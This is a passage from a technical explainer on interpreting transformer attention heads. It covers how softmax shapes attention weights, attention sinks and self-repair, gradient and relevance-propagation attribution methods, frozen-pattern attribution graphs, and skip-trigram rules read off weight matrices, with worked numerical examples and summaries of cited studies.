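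Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the W_OV matrices of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b and applied the sum to the residual vectors of single words. They then tested analogies with the resulting vectors, for example whether Athens − Greece + China lies closer to Beijing than to any other word in the set. The accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The matrices of token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as code to coding.

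A linear map treats all four words of an analogy the same way, so it can improve the analogy only by shrinking the leftover difference between the two sides relative to the distances between words. The improvement therefore suggests that the concept heads' matrices discard much of the information unrelated to meaning. Feucht and colleagues also cut the rank of the sum from 4,096 to 256 without losing accuracy. However, the model never computes this sum, because the heads are in different layers and each has its own attention weights.

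Other heads suppress the tokens they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, and Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, conclude that heads which favour known facts over false statements in a prompt do so through such general suppression. Elhelo and Geva found that between 20% and 36% of the heads they could classify, depending on the model, suppressed at least one kind of output. W_OV may also delete information. If a head attends to its own position and W_OV maps part of the vector there to its negative, adding the output to the vector removes that part. Elhage and colleagues suspected this of heads that have large negative eigenvalues and mostly attend to the present token.

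### Scaling attention patterns by what the head moves

A source token contributes A_ij W_OV x_j, so a large attention weight has little effect if W_OV x_j is short. In the small example, the attention weights from x2 are 0.5 on x1 and 0.5 on x2 itself, but W_OV maps x1 to zero. The two sources look equally important in the attention pattern, but the head's output at that position comes entirely from x2.

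*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed source vector. The paper applies this measure to BERT, where earlier work had found that many heads attend strongly to [SEP], a separator token with no content of its own. For [SEP], the weight and the length of the transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled and [SEP] added little to the head's output. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. The result supports the idea that heads attend to [SEP] when the other tokens hold no useful information for them. Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors in BERT, while attention weights hardly depended on word frequency.

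Elhage and colleagues scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector v_j, before the output matrix is applied. The length of W_OV x_j is the safer choice because, as with W_Q and W_K, one can change W_V and W_O without changing their product, and this can change which of two value vectors is longer.

Length still leaves out direction. Two sources with equal weights that contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel completely, but both look important if we measure only size. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, instead measure how far each contribution points along the layer's total output o_i:

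c_ij = A_ij (o_i · W_OV x_j) / |o_i|².

These numbers sum to one over all sources and heads in the layer, and a source whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative number. To compare the measures, the researchers set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Attention weights alone were the worst guide to which tokens mattered for the models' predictions. Scaling the weights by vector length gave a better guide, and including direction gave the best one.

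The size of the correction depends on the token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the lengths of values vary little within a head, except for the first token of the text. This token is often an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in c_ij for later tokens but only 8% for the first. The first token's values also pointed slightly against those of the other tokens, so attending to it can cancel part of what the head collects from them. Shrinking these values towards zero made the model's predictions worse, which suggests that the sink does more than absorb spare attention. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the average weight on the first token was 46.7% without the gate and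 4.8% with it, perhaps because a gate close to zero lets a head write almost nothing wherever it attends.

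## What the softmax adds between scores and weights

Unlike its score, a source's attention weight depends on every other source in the text. For a fixed destination, write s_j for the score of source j and A_j for its weight. The softmax is then

A_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_l).

The softmax has four effects that are not visible in W_QK. It turns terms added in a score into factors multiplied in the weight. Raising one source's score lowers the weights of the other sources. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. As a weight approaches 0 or 1, it responds less and less to changes in the scores.

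### Four effects

A score is a sum of terms, for example one for each pairing of a destination feature with a source feature. The softmax exponentiates this sum, which turns it into a product before normalization. Suppose 99 of 100 sources score 0, and the last can match the destination in two ways, each adding 3 to its score. Its weight is 0.01 with no match, 0.17 with one, and 0.80 with both. The second match adds about four times as much weight as the first, so a head can approximate a rule that requires both conditions. We can divide the score of 6 evenly between the two matches, but there is no equally natural way to divide the weight of 0.80.

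Sources compete for attention because the weights sum to one, so a source can gain weight only if others lose it. A source can therefore get the most weight without a high score of its own, as long as the other scores are lower. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seems to work this way. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, they found that a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. The head thus lowers the scores of the country's own cities, which shifts weight to the foreign one. Linear attention, which takes less compute, omits the softmax's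 normalisation, and Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Linear Attention*, attribute its weaker performance to the loss of this competition.

The softmax also gives the same weights if the same amount is added to every score, so only differences between scores matter. For example, a head may ignore a source that scores 7 when another scores 12, but attend almost only to it when the rest score 0.

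Saturation means that a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to its score. The slope of A_j with respect to s_j is A_j(1 − A_j), which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.0099 at a weight of 0.99. The same small change in score therefore changes a weight of 0.99 by about 1/25 as much as a weight of 0.5.

### What stays exact

When we divide one weight by another, the denominators cancel:

log(A_j / A_l) = s_j − s_l = x_iᵀ W_QK (x_j − x_l).

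In the small example, with x3 as destination, the scores are 0, 2 and 2, so x2 gets exp(2) ≈ 7.39 times the weight of x1. A fourth token would lower both weights but leave their ratio the same. The bilinear form therefore determines the ratio of attention between two sources, whatever else is in the text, but their combined weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, turned this into a measure for a single source, which they call relative attention. It is the source's score minus the mean score of the others:

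r_j = s_j − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{l≠j} s_l.

This equals the average of log(A_j / A_l) over all the other sources. In the example it is −2 for x1 and 1 for both x2 and x3. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into contributions from parts of the residual vectors. It also has a link to the actual weight: if a source gets more than an equal share, 1/n, its relative attention is positive. To see why, note that the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of their average. This gives

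A_j ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−r_j)),

and the right side exceeds 1/n only if r_j is positive.

A positive relative attention doesn't guarantee that a head attends to a source. If three sources have scores of 0, 3 and −5, the first has a relative attention of 1 but a weight of only 0.05. The source with a score of 3 gets nearly all the weight, while the score of −5 lowers the mean that the first score is compared with.

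Franco and Crovella used relative attention as a linear substitute for the softmax to trace which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) also analyses relative attention instead of the score, because a head attends to a token only if that token scores higher than the others.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, then put the real softmax back. Their method, ACC++, removes contributions one at a time, recomputes the weight after each removal, and stops once the weight falls below a threshold. To choose the order, it uses the fact that adding small amounts c_k to the scores changes the weight of source j by about

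A_j (c_j − Σ_k A_k c_k).

The bracketed term compares what a contribution adds to source j's score with the weighted average of what it adds to all the sources' scores. A contribution that raises every score equally therefore gets no credit. Because the weights change as the scores grow, ACC++ scales all the scores from zero to their actual values and averages this expression along the way.

The resulting graphs of causes are much smaller. On indirect object identification, the two-name task of Adhikari's tiny models but in ordinary English sentences, the average number of links fell from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small. The smaller graphs agreed with previously published circuits about as well as the larger ones. Not all of this reduction comes from the softmax, because ACC++ also defines contributions more finely, as one component writing in one direction,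 whereas the earlier method chose components and directions separately.

### Two cases in which the softmax does little harm

If all scores are close to their mean m, then exp(s_j − m) is approximately 1 + s_j − m. These deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the n exponentials add up to about n · exp(m), and the weights become

A_j ≈ (1/n)(1 + s_j − m).

For scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.2, this gives 0.289, 0.356 and 0.356, while the true weights are 0.290, 0.355 and 0.355. For the scores in the small example, 0, 2 and 2, it gives −0.111, 0.556 and 0.556. A softmax can't produce a negative weight, and the head's output would be 1.111 instead of 0.937. (Some designs allow negative weights on purpose. *ZeroS* (2026) drops the uniform part 1/n and builds a form of linear attention from a remainder that sums to zero.)

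Even where this approximation is good, it makes only the step from scores to weights linear. The head as a whole isn't linear in the residual vectors, because each score is bilinear in the destination and source vectors and multiplies W_OV x_j, which contains the source vector again.

In the other case, one source scores far above the rest. If source j's score exceeds every other score by at least L, the other sources together get at most (n − 1) exp(−L) of the weight. With 100 sources and a lead of 10, that is less than 0.005. Even if every score moves by up to 1, the lead is still at least 8 and the others get at most about 0.03. The head's output stays close to W_OV x_j, so we can treat the weight on j as 1 and leave the scores out of the analysis. This works only when the score changes are small compared with the lead. A change that reverses the lead shifts the weight to a different source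 and can replace the whole output.

The small example fits neither case. Two sources tie for first place, and the scores are too far apart for the linear formula.

### Longer texts

The size of a lead that counts as clear depends on the length of the text. If one source leads by L and all the others tie, its weight is 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−L)):

| Lead | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources |
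|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.96 |

If one source scores 5 higher than each of the others, it gets almost all the attention among 10 sources but only about an eighth among 1,000. To keep the same share, its lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of sources, here by 4.7. A head that looks like an exact lookup on short prompts can therefore spread its attention over many sources on long ones, even though its learned weights and the scores haven't changed.

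In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) encountered this limit in a transformer they designed by hand. To decide whether a logical formula has a solution, their seven-layer model writes out guesses and goes back when one fails. They proved that for any maximum number of variables and clauses, some choice of weights gives the right answer on every formula up to that size. But errors from the softmax prevent one fixed set of weights from working for ever larger formulas. They also trained models on the same procedure, and these generalized to new kinds of formulas with a familiar number of variables, but not to formulas with more variables. This fits the theory, though trained models can also fail on longer inputs for other reasons.

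Length also affects how researchers decide that a head "attends" to a source. The average weight among n sources is 1/n, so a fixed cut-off is far stricter in a long text than in a short one. In ACC++, Franco and colleagues use a threshold of k/n, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. For k = 2.5, the threshold is 0.25 among 10 sources and 0.0025 among 1,000. They chose this range because the distribution of n · A_j had a bend there in all three models they examined. They don't know how well the range carries over to other settings.

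The softmax can add information about position to the residual stream even if the scores contain none, because the weights depend on the number of sources. With a causal mask, the destination at position i has i sources, so if all scores are equal, each source gets a weight of 1/i. A head that gives only the first token a nonzero value would then write a vector whose length is proportional to 1/i.

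### When gradients miss a cause

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. They replace one internal value with the value it takes on a different prompt and measure how the output changes. This requires a separate run for each value, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, treating the output as a linear function of each value.

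Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, show that saturation can make this estimate badly wrong. If we replace a single key, only one score changes for a given destination, and the weight is a sigmoid function of that score:

A_j = 1 / (1 + exp(b − s_j)), where b = log Σ_{l≠j} exp(s_l).

Suppose s_j is 10 above b on the original prompt and 10 below b with the key from the other prompt. The weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The slope at the starting point is 0.000045, so for a change of −20 the gradient predicts a drop of 0.0009, which is too small by a factor of more than 1,000.

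Their correction recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key, and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs. On a prompt pair they tested with Pythia-12B, the uncorrected method ranked many important queries and keys far too low. In many of these cases, replacing the query or key changed attention substantially. Recomputing the softmax removed most of the errors.

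This makes the estimate accurate for one query or key at a time. But if two sources carry the same information, the true effect of changing either one alone may be close to zero.

### Attention self-repair

When one source's score falls, the softmax shifts weight from it to the remaining high-scoring sources, and if they supply similar values, the output hardly changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

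The gradient shows why. Let z be an output of the model, such as a logit, and let g_k be the change in z per unit of weight on source k. Raising s_j increases A_j at the rate A_j(1 − A_j) and decreases each other weight A_k at the rate A_j A_k. Adding up these effects on z gives

∂z/∂s_j = A_j(1 − A_j) g_j − Σ_{k≠j} A_j A_k g_k = A_j Σ_{k≠j} A_k (g_j − g_k).

The last step replaces 1 − A_j with the sum of the other weights. Each term contains the difference between two sources' effects. If all sources with substantial weight affect z equally, the gradient almost vanishes, however large that common effect is. Unlike saturation, this doesn't require any weight to be close to 1.

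In the small example, let z be the number that the head writes at x3. Then g is 0 for x1 and 1 for the other two sources. The gradient for the score of x2 is 0.468 × 0.063 = 0.030, although each unit of weight on x2 adds a full unit to the output. Changing the scores outright has a similar result (outputs calculated from unrounded weights):

| Change | Weights on x1, x2, x3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
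| None | 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 | 0.937 |
| Score of x2 set to 0 | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 | 0.893 |
| Score of x3 set to 0 | 0.107, 0.787, 0.107 | 0.893 |
| Both set to 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.667 |

Each change alone lowers the output by 0.043, so the two separate effects add up to 0.086. Making both changes at once lowers it by 0.270, about three times as much. Anyone who tests one source at a time would conclude that neither high score matters much.

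To see how often this happens in language models, Edin and colleagues looked for cases where at least one weight in the row was in the top 1% by importance (g_j A_j), at least two sources had weights above 0.01, and the values of g for those sources were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. They found such cases in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, for Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

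So self-repair is widespread, but these counts don't measure what share of a model's important attention it affects. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, because Edin and colleagues chose them only to get a set of cases they could count and plot.

Edin and colleagues' remedy, GIM, changes how gradients pass backwards through the model. It halves all the scores before calculating the softmax's gradient, which flattens the weights so that sources with different effects count for more in the sum. In the small example, the weights become 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422. Putting these into the gradient formula raises the estimated effect of setting both high scores to 0 from 0.119 to 0.262, close to the true 0.270. The match won't always be this good, since they found the method by trial and error and chose the factor of two from tests on one model.

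GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant and corrects for double counting that arises because the score is bilinear. If the same vector supplies both the query and the key, the gradient counts its effect once through each. Edin and colleagues give a scalar example with x = 3, W_Q = 4 and W_K = 5. The score is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting x to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. GIM therefore divides the gradient by two, which is only a rough correction when a component affects the query much more than the key.

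Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well methods find the parts of a model responsible for its answers. The tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and science questions, and the four models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The main score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when only the selected parts are kept, averaged over selections of different sizes. It can exceed 1 because a selection may leave out parts that favour wrong answers. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on all the tasks and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. On a second measure, of how closely the selected parts reproduce the full model's behaviour, GIM tied with the best earlier method at 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider this measure flawed because it penalises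 methods for correctly finding parts that hurt performance.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting self-repair. Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time, but on a related task, ranking input tokens by importance. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, one measure of accuracy was 0.69 with all three corrections. It fell to 0.36 without the layer normalisation step and to 0.45 without the division by two, but only to 0.68 without the flattened softmax. The flattening mattered more in some other cases, and in a few the ranking was better without it. Most of GIM's advantage on this task therefore seems to come from the other two corrections.

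The right effect to estimate depends on whether the scores would change together or separately. Edin and colleagues compare self-repair to a firing squad in which two soldiers both hit the prisoner. Stopping either one changes nothing, so testing them separately would suggest that neither was responsible. GIM assumes that interacting scores always change together, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge can be false. If an intervention would change only one score, the small individual effect is correct and GIM overstates it. The method of Kramár and colleagues estimates the individual effect, so the two methods can give different results for the same key without either being wrong.

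### Attention sinks and priority rules

When no source is relevant, many heads attend to a sink, usually the first token of the text. The formula shows what this does. If the sink has score c, the weight of any other source is

A_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(c) + Σ exp(s_l)),

where the sum now runs over the sources other than the sink. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing until some other score approaches or exceeds c. The sink's score thus works as an adjustable threshold. With c = 10 and 99 other sources at 0, the others get less than 0.5% of the weight. If one of them rises to 20, it gets more than 99.99%.

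Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, traced sinks on the indirect object task to what they call control signals, components of the residual vectors that steer attention towards the sink. They found these signals in the source tokens in GPT-2 and in the destination tokens in Gemma-2 2B. Either location is possible because the score is a product of a source term and a destination term. Some of the signals lie in nearly the same direction for several heads, so a single signal may affect many heads at once.

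A sink is a special case of a priority rule. As Luger and colleagues point out, a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score than B. Suppose A scores 20, B scores 10 and all other sources score 0, in a text of 100 tokens. The weight on B is then 0.996 if A is absent and 0.00005 if A is present. B's score is 10 in both cases, so its weight changes only because A's score enters the softmax. Heads that respond to the absence of a token, or to the number of tokens of some kind, also rely on this competition between scores in the softmax.

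How often heads use priority rules other than sinks is an open question. Luger and colleagues raise it and note that they have so far studied only one destination and one source at a time, which cannot reveal any rule based on competition. Finding such rules would require comparing the scores of all the sources in a text, or adding and removing A and measuring how the weight on B changes.

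## Holding the attention pattern fixed

Many methods for tracing a model's computation avoid the softmax by treating the attention weights as fixed. In the best-known version, a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a second run of the model reuses the attention patterns from the first.

With the weights A_ij constant, a head's output Σ A_ij W_OV x_j is linear in the residual vectors. In an attention-only model, each layer only adds such outputs to the residual stream, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers there are. If the model uses layer normalisation, one also has to record and freeze its divisors to keep the whole map linear, because they depend on the input. MLPs stay nonlinear and need separate treatment.

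Each text has its own attention patterns and therefore its own linear function. Applying one text's patterns to another text of the same length generally gives a different result from the model's own output for that second text.

### Account, prediction and explanation

Researchers use frozen patterns to support three kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse:

- an account of one run, which states how much each source contributed to the output the model actually produced;
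- a prediction of how the output would change if the input changed;
- an explanation of why the head attended where it did.

When the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is always exactly the sum of the contributions from each source. In the small example, with x3 as destination, the three sources contribute 0, 0.468 and 0.468, which add up to the head's output of 0.937, apart from rounding.

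A prediction is correct only if the real weights would have stayed the same. Suppose we replace x2 with the zero vector in the head's input. With the pattern frozen, the output falls by 0.468. In the real head, the score of x2 drops from 2 to 0, the weight on x3 rises from 0.468 to 0.787, and the output falls by only 0.150. Other changes to x2 give errors of different sizes and in both directions:

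| Change to x2 | Change in output, pattern frozen | Real change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with the zero vector | −0.468 | −0.150 |
| Deleted from the text | −0.468 | −0.056 |
| Doubled | +0.468 | +0.914 |

The prediction is exact for changes that don't affect the scores. For example, if the head's value were the first coordinate instead of the second, adding 1 to the first coordinate of x2 would not affect its key, and the output would rise by exactly 0.468. The prediction is also nearly exact if one source's score is so far above the others that the source still gets nearly all the attention after the change.

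Freezing the attention pattern never explains why a head attends where it does, because the attention weights enter the calculation as fixed numbers. If two heads have the same W_OV and the same pattern on a text, their frozen calculations are identical, even if one head attends by content and the other by position. To tell them apart, we have to examine their attention scores or change the text.

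### Direct feature attribution

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of an attention layer has a feature whose activation depends on the dot product of that output with a vector e. The output is a sum over heads h and sources j, so the dot product is too:

e · output_i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij e · (W_OV^h x_j).

Each term is one head's contribution from one source. This split is called direct feature attribution. In the small example, a feature with e = (1, 0) receives 0, 0.468 and 0.468 from the three sources. Since x_j is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier layers, we can split each term again and see which earlier component supplied the feature. The calculation needs only one recorded run.

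### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the same idea to whole models, including their MLPs. For a given prompt, they build a graph of how features influence one another and the logits:

1. They train a transcoder, a network of sparse features that resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
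2. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and normalisation divisors.
3. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction and add the reconstruction error as a constant.
4. For each pair of features, they add up all the linear paths from one to the other, through the residual stream and the W_OV matrices. Multiplying the total by the first feature's activation gives the strength of the connection.

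On this prompt, the "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The input to each feature, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming connections. The full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounts for.

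The match is exact because the error terms make up whatever the transcoder misses. Without these terms, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

In one example, the model has to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and it answers "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features for producing that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

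### Tests on the original model

To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model and measured how the activations of later features changed. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause this, since the original model recomputes its divisors after a perturbation.

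The experiments also held the attention patterns fixed in the original model, so they measure how well the graph predicts the model's behavior when those patterns can't change. They don't test whether freezing attention is harmless, because that would require measuring how far the patterns would otherwise have changed. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that under these conditions direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed", so the informative part of the test is whether effects continue through intermediate features as the graph predicts.

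Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, and used it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their strength on a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). This supports the graph's intermediate step from city to state, but such strong interventions test the direction of an effect better than its size. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change an output, and suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

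The graphs are least useful when the interesting question is why a head attended to a particular token. One prompt from Ameisen and colleagues mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended there because the preceding word was "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" mainly to a feature that responds to the tokens after "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945, the year listed there, as correct.

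Ameisen and colleagues write that holding the attention pattern fixed makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, and that they chose their case studies to avoid the problem. Their successes are therefore weak evidence of how often the method works on an arbitrary prompt. Kamath and colleagues later added attributions for the attention scores to explain the pattern.

### Freezing and the gradient

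The gradient also gives a linear map for each text, but it includes the slope of the softmax. Write o_i for the head's output at the destination. For any source j other than the destination itself, the derivative is

∂o_i/∂x_j = A_ij W_OV + A_ij (W_OV x_j − o_i) x_iᵀ W_QK.

Freezing the attention pattern keeps only the first term. The second term describes how a change in x_j shifts attention towards or away from position j. It is zero if the vector supplied by j equals the head's overall output, because shifting attention towards or away from j then leaves the output unchanged.

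For x2 in the small example, multiplying the derivative by x2 gives 0.468 from the first term and 0.059 from the second, which sum to 0.528 before rounding. Lengthening x2 by 1% raises the output by 0.0053, as the gradient predicts, while the frozen pattern predicts 0.0047. Freezing is therefore not a local approximation in the usual sense, because it can be wrong even for tiny changes. For large changes, either method can be far off. The gradient predicts that replacing x2 with zero lowers the output by 0.528, which is further from the true decrease of 0.150 than the frozen prediction is.

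The gradient does not account exactly for the head's output either. Gradient × input, a common method for attributing an output to its inputs, multiplies each input by its gradient. For the three sources, this gives 0, 0.528 and 0.646, which add up to 1.174, although the head writes only 0.937. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces such discrepancies to the attention-weighted covariance between the scores and the source vectors. In the example, the weighted covariance between the scores and the values is 0.119, and the excess is twice that.

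Layer normalisation has the opposite problem. Multiplying its input by a constant leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient × input attributions add up to nearly zero, whatever the output is.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods that work backwards from the model's output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. They are designed to keep the total constant, so that the attributions add up. To do this in transformers, Ali and colleagues treat attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. In practice, they block the gradient at these two places and apply gradient × input to the rest.

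For one head, this is again equivalent to holding the attention pattern fixed, so it attributes nothing to the destination's query. On text, image and molecule classification tasks, the method outperformed existing methods in most cases.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that blocking the gradient at the softmax avoids the problem instead of solving it. Their method gives half of each contribution A_j v_j to the attention weight and half to the value. It then passes the weight's share back through the softmax. If R_j is the share of weight A_j, the score s_j receives

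s_j (R_j − A_j Σ_k R_k).

These amounts need not add up to the total that reached the weights. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a built-in bias of the softmax, because the softmax outputs 1/n for each of n sources even when all scores are zero. AttnLRP then divides each score's share equally between query and key. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the softmax rule equals gradient × input for that step, so AttnLRP does use the softmax's slope.

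In the small example, the methods give the following attributions:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 0 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.937 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.528 | 0.646 | 1.174 |
| AttnLRP | 0 | 0.249 | 0.279 | 0.528 |
| Real loss if the vector is set to zero | 0 | 0.150 | 0.603 | 0.753 |

None of the methods matches the real losses. AttnLRP comes closest for x2. The real loss for x3 is large because x3 is also the destination, and without its query the head attends equally to all three sources. Freezing the pattern leaves out this part of the loss.

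Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP gives more faithful attributions than earlier methods on several language and vision models. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a different test. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, masked one token at a time, and compared the change in the output with each method's attributions. On SST, a dataset of short texts, the average correlation was 0.52 with constant attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers.

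You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, in order of their attributed importance, and measured how well each ordering separated important tokens from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), and constant weights did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Ordering the tokens by the measured effect of removing each one alone did worse than both methods on both datasets (0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB). The effect of removing a token alone therefore only imperfectly predicts its effect when other tokens are also missing, as expected if attention self-repair is common.

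So the better method depends on which change one wants to predict, and the best correlation, 0.52, is only moderate. The errors may come partly from the MLPs, which these methods also have to approximate. The comparison covers just one language model, and masking tokens may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

You et al. also object that the result of AttnLRP's equal splitting depends on the order of multiplication. Take the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If we compute it as (2 · 3) · 4, the factors receive 6, 6 and 12, but if we compute it as 2 · (3 · 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. In a small image model without a softmax, where both orders are possible and give the same output, the two sets of attributions had a correlation of 0.79. Freezing the attention pattern avoids this ambiguity at the product of weight and value, because only the value still counts as an input.

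### Exact linear maps of whole models

If one also freezes part of each MLP, the whole model becomes linear for a given text. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this for open models from six families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Many recent MLPs multiply two functions of their input, and Golden freezes one of them along with the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The model's final vector y, from which it predicts the next token, is then

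y = Σ J_i x_i,

where x_i is the embedding of token i and J_i is a matrix calculated for this text. The sum reproduces y with a relative error of about one in a million, which comes from rounding. The ordinary gradient, used in the same way, does not reproduce it.

The matrices show which directions in the token embeddings contributed to the output, given the frozen quantities. Golden finds that a few directions dominate each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions correspond to possible next words such as "most".

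The exact match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ / |x|² maps x exactly to y, regardless of how the model computed y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's weights, but they still depend on which values we hold fixed. If an MLP multiplies 3 by 4, we can hold the 3 fixed and treat the 4 as the variable, or the reverse. Both give 12, but they attribute it to different inputs.

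Golden also notes that the map holds only for the exact input and that the matrices are very different a short distance away. The map is therefore not local, despite the paper's title (a later version is titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*). Golden considers this less of a problem for language models, because their inputs are always tokens and never arbitrary points in between. But replacing one token with another usually changes the input by much more than a small step, and it requires recomputing all the matrices.

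In a pilot experiment, Golden took the matrices of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into the same layer's activations on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge", and two other models also generated text about the bridge. The matrices evidently carry some information over to new text, but one example per model is too few to tell how reliably.

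## Rules read off the weights and how well they predict a head

Golden's matrices describe a model on one text, whereas researchers can read a rule off W_QK and W_OV before running the model, and that rule should hold on every text.

The simplest rules of this kind date from 2021, when Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with a single layer. Apart from position, both vectors in an attention score are then plain token embeddings. Multiplying the embeddings into W_QK on both sides gives a table with one score for each pair of a destination token b and a source token a:

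score(b, a) = e_bᵀ W_QK e_a.

The expanded matrix W_U W_OV W_E is a second table, which lists the effect of each source token on each logit. If the first table has a large entry for b and a, and the second has a large entry for c and a, the head implements the skip-trigram

[a] ... [b] → [c].

In words, if a occurs anywhere earlier in the text and b is the current token, the head makes c more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues found examples such as these:

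| Source | Destination | Next token | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | Completes a phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | Continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament |
| Ralph | R | alph | Completes a name that the tokenizer has split |
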